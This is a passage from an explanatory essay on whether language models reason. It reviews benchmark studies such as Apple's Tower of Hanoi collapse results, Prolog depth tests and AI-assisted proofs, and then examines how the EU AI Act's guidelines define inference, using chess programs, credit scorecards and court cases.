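GPT-4 often still did better than chance on the altered tasks, so Wu and colleagues concluded that memorisation and reasoning can coexist. A set of programming challenges gave stronger evidence of memorisation. GPT-4 solved all ten published before 2021, when its training data ended, and none of the ten published later.

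GPT-4's success on a simple puzzle about siblings rose and fell sharply when only the numbers of brothers and sisters changed. If a girl has three brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters, because the girl herself counts. The method is always to add one to the girl's number of sisters. Careless people also forget to count the girl, but their success is unlikely to depend so much on whether she has two sisters or four.

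These results are too old to tell us much about current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when success required consistent answers across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group.

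The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models got wrong in trial runs, so it exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions. Visual perception problems accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Small changes can still cause models of late 2026 to make mistakes, but many of the remaining mistakes may come from misreading a picture rather than from drawing the wrong conclusion.

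A more demanding test of transfer removes the familiar words from a problem. In one comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly written planning tasks, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. The model did worse when researchers replaced meaningful names with meaningless ones, but it remained competitive with the best planning programs. It evidently relied partly on familiar words but could also plan without them.

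### Shortcuts in visual analogies

A high score can also hide an unintended method. In 2025, Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models did very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'", according to Quanta Magazine.

Suppose each example in such a puzzle shows three bars, and the solution keeps only the tallest. If the tallest bar is also red in every example, "keep the red bar" fits just as well. The two rules give different answers only when the tallest bar isn't red, much as plus and quus differ only for sums outside the examples.

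A model that keeps the red bar is still following a rule, and the rule works for any number of new puzzles with a red bar. The finding is better evidence that models use unintended features than that they follow no rule. The models in the study were from 2025 and already had high scores, so higher scores since then would not show that the shortcuts have gone.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence of failure comes from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. To move n disks, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves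 the other n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

or 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of red and blue checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

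The researchers tried each puzzle 25 times at each size with models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to almost zero. On River Crossing it mostly collapsed at three pairs, although the solution takes only 11 moves. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, though they were well below their length limit. Including the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

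In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the critic Gary Marcus took the result as further evidence that models don't reason reliably beyond their training data. Others objected to the tests. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, but Apple had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs, which did not change their conclusion because the models had already failed at three pairs.

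Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space or cut their answers short. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes roughly 330,000 tokens, but Claude and DeepSeek were limited to 64,000. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one. But textbooks have printed that program many times, so the models may have reproduced it from their training data.

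Lack of space also can't explain a failure at eight disks, where the moves take up only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped early to avoid a long answer, and one model did write that it would stop for that reason. But Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and stopping early doesn't explain a wrong move.

A steady rate of small errors could produce a sudden collapse on its own. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of completing the whole puzzle is

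p^(2ⁿ − 1)

With p at 99%, the formula gives 73% for five disks, 28% for seven and 8% for eight. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula but also treats an abrupt collapse as a sign that a model is using heuristics rather than an algorithm. In the Tower of Hanoi, an abrupt collapse doesn't show this, because the formula predicts the same collapse for a model that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips.

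Yet a constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If it solved 95% of those puzzles and made errors at the same rate per move with eight disks, it should have solved about 66% of the larger puzzles, but its solutions were nearly always wrong. It also made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. Something other than the number of moves made the larger puzzles harder, perhaps the need to keep track of more disks.

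Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities further in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no answer had to be long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. They also tested it on River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, and it solved them with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. Such a crossing can take 197 trips but needs little planning, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work.

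### Do newer models still collapse?

OpenAI's Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were due to a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Utsho and colleagues reported similar collapses on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. But the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, came out before GPT-5.5, so their results don't show whether Bubeck is right.

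GPT-5.5 did take a different test of long, simple deductions. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, gave eight reasoning models lists of facts and rules and asked whether a particular statement followed. A rule might state that

p(X, Y) holds if q(Y, X) and s(X) hold

To prove p(a, b), a model therefore has to prove q(b, a) and s(a), each of which may depend on a further rule. Only one rule leads to each kind of statement, so the model never has to choose between rules. The hardest problems were 22 rules deep and about 62,000 tokens long. Half the statements could be proved, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

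Most of the models scored close to chance beyond a depth of ten. GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate up to a depth of 16, but scored only 67% at 20. An ordinary interpreter for Prolog, a programming language based on logic, solved even the largest problems in half a second. The models increasingly answered that nothing could be proved, and were sometimes right by luck. At the greatest depth, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements, but only 34 of its explanations identified the missing fact.

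The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for the Qwen models, and might have done better with a higher limit. Longer inputs also contributed to the failures. To separate the effects of length and depth, the researchers gave four open models questions of different depths about the same text. Average accuracy fell from 85.5% for looking up a single fact to 68.3% at a depth of ten, so the number of steps mattered even when the length of the text stayed the same.

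GPT-5.5 may well solve Apple's puzzles, as Bubeck says, but it still had a limit on a task that required only patience and accuracy. Kambhampati calls such a limit the "inference horizon". It is generally higher in newer models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on written logical proofs and found that Gemini 3.1 was nearly perfect even on the longer problems, while GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40% on the longest.

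Training models to write out their reasoning also makes a large difference. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found error rates above 85% for one model without such training, while error rates for reasoning models peaked below 3.5%. Even when errors were rare, they still built up as chains got longer.

### Two open problems solved in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form an equilateral triangle, which gives three such pairs, and four points can give at most five. The hard part is finding how fast the maximum grows with n. A general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved this unit distance problem in May 2026, in a single attempt and without using the proof assistant Lean.

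The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers for which the sum itself has no value. According to the hypothesis, every point where the extended function equals zero has a real part of ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. These points determine how far the prime numbers depart from a smooth distribution.

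"An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Besides posing the question, Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

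The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", certified it the next day after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines. Alpöge therefore deserves part of the credit for the discovery, while the certainty that the proof is correct comes from Lean and the people who ran the checks.

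### Can retrieval explain a new proof?

If Kambhampati is right that reasoning models perform approximate retrieval, a model doesn't have to learn a general method of reasoning. It can learn what reasoning steps look like from many examples and combine similar steps into a plausible result, which a person or program can then verify. This would explain why models have improved so much in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results and training can reward the correct ones.

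Retrieval in the ordinary sense can't explain either proof, because no one had written them before. Models could still have retrieved the parts, since new proofs usually combine known techniques, but something would have to select parts that fit together. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and each step has ten plausible continuations, only one of which works. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. If a checker could identify the right continuation at every step, a model would need at most 1,000 tries.

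Real checkers give less help than that, since Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the theorem. The model didn't use Lean for the unit distance problem, so it had to select the useful steps itself, in its layers and its chain of thought. Kambhampati could call this selection part of approximate retrieval. But Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist also retrieved possible steps and kept the ones that led to a proof, so the disagreement is partly about what to call this process.

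The hypothesis is better at explaining unreliability. A system that learned its steps from examples should do worse on long or unfamiliar problems, as GPT-5.5 did on the deep Prolog problems. A system with an exact general rule would do worse on them only if it ran out of time or memory.

A new proof is weak evidence of reliability, because a model needs to succeed only once to produce it. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a checker can identify. Even a problem solved on the first attempt may be one of many that the model tried, most of them without success. Mathematicians also fail far more often than they succeed, and their successes don't show that they would get every long calculation right.

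A new proof does not by itself set language models apart from other software. EQP proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, and it could not have retrieved that proof from anywhere. It applied rules that programmers had given it to equations that mathematicians had written down. OpenAI's model is more unusual because it was a general-purpose model that nobody had built for geometry.

### Breadth and reliability

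A calculator does arithmetic correctly if the numbers fit its display, but it can't do anything else. Most of the programs in the earlier sections are similarly narrow to some degree. Stockfish plays chess far better than any person, but it would need new code to follow a newly invented rule. A SAT solver or a Prolog interpreter can work on problems from any field, but only after someone has translated them into the form it requires.

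The standard Python interpreter runs Python programs without error, but it would get the wrong result on a ThonPy program whenever the position of an item mattered, because it would still count from 0. It cannot use the sentence that explains the change, whereas GPT-4 could apply it some of the time. The interpreter is the better reasoner if the standard is following rules exactly, but only GPT-4 could adapt to a rule it had just been told.

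A program can therefore have great breadth and little reliability, or the reverse. Models can gain reliability by writing a program and letting a computer run it, as they did for Lawsen's 15 disks. Shojaee and colleagues object that this would not show whether the model understands the problem, and compare it to a student using software in an exam on integration. The objection is fair for a puzzle with a well-known solution, but weaker for a new problem, where the student would first have to work out what to integrate.

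Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning. In mathematics, Lean can provide much of that reliability by rejecting incorrect proofs. Mitchell told the magazine that people also need to be able to trust answers in fields without such a check, and in those fields it matters more whether a model was right for the right reason.

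## Where European law draws the line between software and AI

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and leaves most other software alone, using inference as the test to separate them. A company that sells software for hiring or lending in Europe may therefore have to work out whether its program infers. Fines can reach 7% of annual worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI and 3% for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report.

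### What the law means by "infer"

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after its release, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

Much of the definition would fit a calculator. The word "may" makes adaptation optional. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system is autonomous enough if a person types in the input and the system produces the output by itself. Inference is therefore almost the only part of the definition that can separate AI from other software.

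*Recital 12*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, defines the capability to infer as both the process of obtaining outputs and the ability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The techniques that make this possible are machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The recital excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and it requires inference to go beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". Because reasoning is only one of those three alternatives, a program can infer in the legal sense without reasoning.

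Every program obtains outputs, so the first meaning excludes no program. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues noticed this in *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), before the guidelines appeared. They thought one could argue that every program infers from a symbolic representation, and preferred to ask whether a system infers *how* to produce its outputs. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the computer, would fail this narrower test.

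The European Commission adopted its guidelines on 29 July 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission cites the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". According to a note in the standard, a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. A calculator adding 27 and 58 could meet this definition, with those numbers as its premises and 85 as its conclusion.

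But the Commission says only that its reading does not contradict the standard. It takes "infers how" to refer to the building phase, when developers use AI techniques to create the system. The legal test therefore depends largely on where a program's rules came from, whereas most accounts of reasoning, including those of Boghossian and of Lawrence and Maasch, concern what happens when someone or something applies the rules.

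### Calculators, compressors, bots and worms

According to the European Commission, the definition excludes ordinary spreadsheets and database queries, such as a search for everyone who bought a certain product last month (paragraph 46). It also excludes a chess program that uses minimax with a heuristic evaluation function (paragraph 48) and a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's temperatures (paragraph 50). The definition includes systems that learn from data, such as spam filters and language models (paragraphs 32 to 38). It also includes deductive engines and expert systems, such as early medical diagnosis programs that applied rules collected from doctors to a patient's symptoms (paragraph 39).

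The guidelines do not mention calculators, compressors or malware. The classifications below apply the guidelines' wording to programs from earlier sections and have no official standing.

| Program | AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | Engineers fixed every rule |
| gzip | Probably not | It fits its codes to each file, but only by counting symbols |
| Morris worm, Stuxnet | No | Their authors wrote every condition |
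| Deep Blue | No | It closely matches the Commission's chess example |
| F.E.A.R. planner | Unclear | Paragraph 39 covers searching and chaining, but paragraph 48 excludes predefined rules |
| SAT solver, theorem prover | Yes | Both are deductive engines |
| Leela's network | Yes | It learned to choose moves from data |
| Stockfish since 2020 | Probably | Its search is hand-written, but its evaluation network learned from data |
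| CLOSEDQUORUM | Probably | Language models choose its actions |

The amount of damage a program does has no bearing on the definition, so Stuxnet could sabotage centrifuges and still be ordinary software.

Gzip literally derives something from data, since the code it fits to a file is a small statistical model of that file, but this model is hard to distinguish from the averages the Commission excludes. The text classifier that Zhiying Jiang and colleagues built on gzip is a harder case because it copies the labels of the most similar texts, a standard machine-learning method called k-nearest neighbours. Gzip may therefore be ordinary software when used to compress files but part of an AI system when used to classify news articles.

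Stockfish probably became an AI system under European law in 2020, when its developers added the neural network. Paragraph 42 excludes machine learning that only speeds up an established method, for instance by supplying "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". Paragraph 45 limits this exclusion to improvements in computing performance, as opposed to changes in how a system makes decisions. Stockfish's network affects which move it plays, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

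The calculator clearly reasons by Lawrence and Maasch's standard of exact rule application, and the language model is the doubtful case, whereas under the AI Act the language model clearly infers and the calculator does not. Even a network that learned only associations, with no general rule in Shea's sense, would count as inferring under the Act because it derived those associations from data.

### Rules written by people

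Neither human-written rules nor a lack of learning from data can explain why the Commission excludes minimax programs but counts expert systems and deductive engines as AI. People wrote the rules for all of them. The Commission contrasts minimax programs with systems that learn from data, but it also describes expert systems and deductive engines as working "instead of learning from data".

Paragraph 39 adds to the difficulty by listing "sorting, searching, matching, chaining" among the operations with which such systems can "reason" (the quotation marks are the Commission's). Minimax is a search, and sorting also appears in paragraph 46 as something a database does without being AI. Paragraph 39 counts early medical expert systems as AI, but paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ.

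Data Protection Report traces the problem to recital 12, which excludes rules defined solely by people but includes approaches whose rules people define. It suggests that the Commission may be separating basic rules from complex ones. That distinction doesn't work well for chess, since the blog itself calls the excluded chess computer "ground-breaking and highly complex". If that computer is Deep Blue, its builders also drew on advice from grandmasters, and it is hard to see why encoding doctors' knowledge makes a program AI but encoding grandmasters' knowledge does not.

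A better test might be whether a program keeps its knowledge separate from the code that uses it, as a SAT solver does with its clauses. Many chess programs have the rules written into the code. The F.E.A.R. planner would be an AI system by this test, because designers can add actions without changing the search. The test would fit the recital's phrase about inferring from "encoded knowledge". But the Commission doesn't use it, and paragraph 39 includes "search and optimisation methods" without this condition.

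### Old methods and credit scores

Paragraph 42 concerns linear and logistic regression, two statistical methods that are much older than modern machine learning. A bank can use logistic regression to estimate the probability that a borrower will default:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Each x is a fact about the borrower, such as income or the number of late payments. The developers choose the form of the equation, and data from past borrowers determine the weights w and the constant b.

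The European Commission places systems that improve or speed up such methods outside the definition. It grants that these models have the capacity to infer but says that "they do not transcend 'basic data processing'". It adds that many years of use could be one sign that a system does not. In paragraph 49, it also excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if they technically use machine learning.

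The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, criticised these passages when the guidelines first appeared in February 2025. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) points out that, according to recital 12, the capacity to infer transcends basic data processing, so a model with that capacity cannot be basic. ICCL also calls it "bizarre" to consider how long a method has been in use. The version adopted in July kept the passages ICCL had quoted.

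ICCL is right about the contradiction. A method's age may indicate how well people understand its risks, but it doesn't determine whether the method infers. Otherwise, a system would lose the capacity to infer simply by staying in use. ICCL also argues that logistic regression is excluded only when it is used to improve mathematical optimisation, and remains covered when it helps decide, for example, who receives public benefits. This reading makes better sense of the Act, but the wording of paragraph 42 is too confused to establish it.

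The answer matters to banks because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and many banks rely on logistic regression for it. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, proposes sorting systems by how much the data shape them:

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression |
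| 2 | Which of several prepared options to use | Automatic selection of variables |
| 3 | The structure of the rule itself | Decision trees, k-nearest neighbours |
| 4 | The representations that the rule works on | Neural networks, including language models |

If paragraph 42 excludes regression, the law covers levels 3 and 4 but not level 1, and level 2 is uncertain. If fitting numbers to data is enough to "derive" a model, the law also covers level 1.

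To see what difference this makes, Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven built two credit scorecards from data on the same 150,000 borrowers. For one, they chose the variables and divided each into bands, such as ranges of income, then used logistic regression to set the weights. For the other, an algorithm made the bands and selected the variables within limits the researchers set. The first scorecard is at level 1 and the second at level 3, so on one reading of the guidelines only the second is an AI system.

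The two scorecards performed almost equally well. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the manual scorecard rated the defaulter as the greater risk 85.0% of the time, and the automated one 85.2%. Both methods produced the same bands for the number of payments between 30 and 59 days late.

A finished scorecard is only a list of points to add up. In one example, a borrower with no such late payments gets 8 points and a borrower with one gets −13. Every 20 points double the odds of repayment, so one late payment cuts the odds by slightly more than half. A clerk with a pocket calculator could apply either scorecard. Whether a bank's scorecard infers in the legal sense may therefore depend on work people finished before the first customer applied for a loan.

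Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) warn in *What are AI systems?* that a developer could get around the law by putting the results of machine learning into a rule-based program and then claiming that the program is not AI. They use COMPAS, a tool for estimating how likely an offender is to commit another crime, to show that technically simple software can have high-risk results. They suggest looking at how far people can control a system instead of how complex its technique is. That test would relate more closely to the harm the law is meant to prevent, though regulators would still have to decide how much control is enough.

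### A law about risk

The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while encouraging the use of AI, and the Commission was not trying to define thought. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. A theorem prover may be an AI system in law, but a mathematician who uses one to check a proof has no new duties as a result. The Act's purpose also helps explain the exclusion of old methods. Data Protection Report suggests the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand.

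The law firm Linklaters argues in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* that the vagueness may matter little in practice, because the most heavily regulated uses will often need technology that is clearly AI, and for other uses the question is "largely academic". This is plausible for face recognition but less convincing for credit scoring, where a simple formula can decide whether someone gets a loan.

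### Amendments and court cases in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act for the first time in July 2026. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, reports that the deadline for high-risk uses such as credit scoring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the definition of an AI system unchanged. In Article 3, it changes only the definition of a safety component and adds two definitions of smaller companies. Its revised Article 10 still has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems developed without training a model. Legislators evidently still expect some AI systems to run on knowledge that people wrote down, so regulators cannot resolve the conflict in the guidelines by treating machine learning as the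 only kind of AI.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on AI definitions under act* (2025) reports that the Commission said in 2025 that its guidelines on the definition of AI would "evolve over time". The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines deal instead with which AI systems are high-risk.

Two Bulgarian cases have brought the Act before the Court of Justice. In the first, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer says the company's automatic method of calculating fees falls under Article 86(1), which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI. The official notice, EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), calls the bills "automated decisions". But if the company's program only multiplies minutes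 by a price and adds the results, as a calculator could, it automates billing without inferring anything, and under paragraph 46 it would not be an AI system.

The second case, between two insurers, involves an expert's report produced with software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending and says the expert used the software for actuarial arithmetic.

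Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, doubts that either case can succeed under Article 86 yet, partly because of timing. The judges could therefore decide both cases without ruling on what "infer" means. Until they rule on that, national regulators and courts can depart from the Commission's guidelines, including its view of chess programs.
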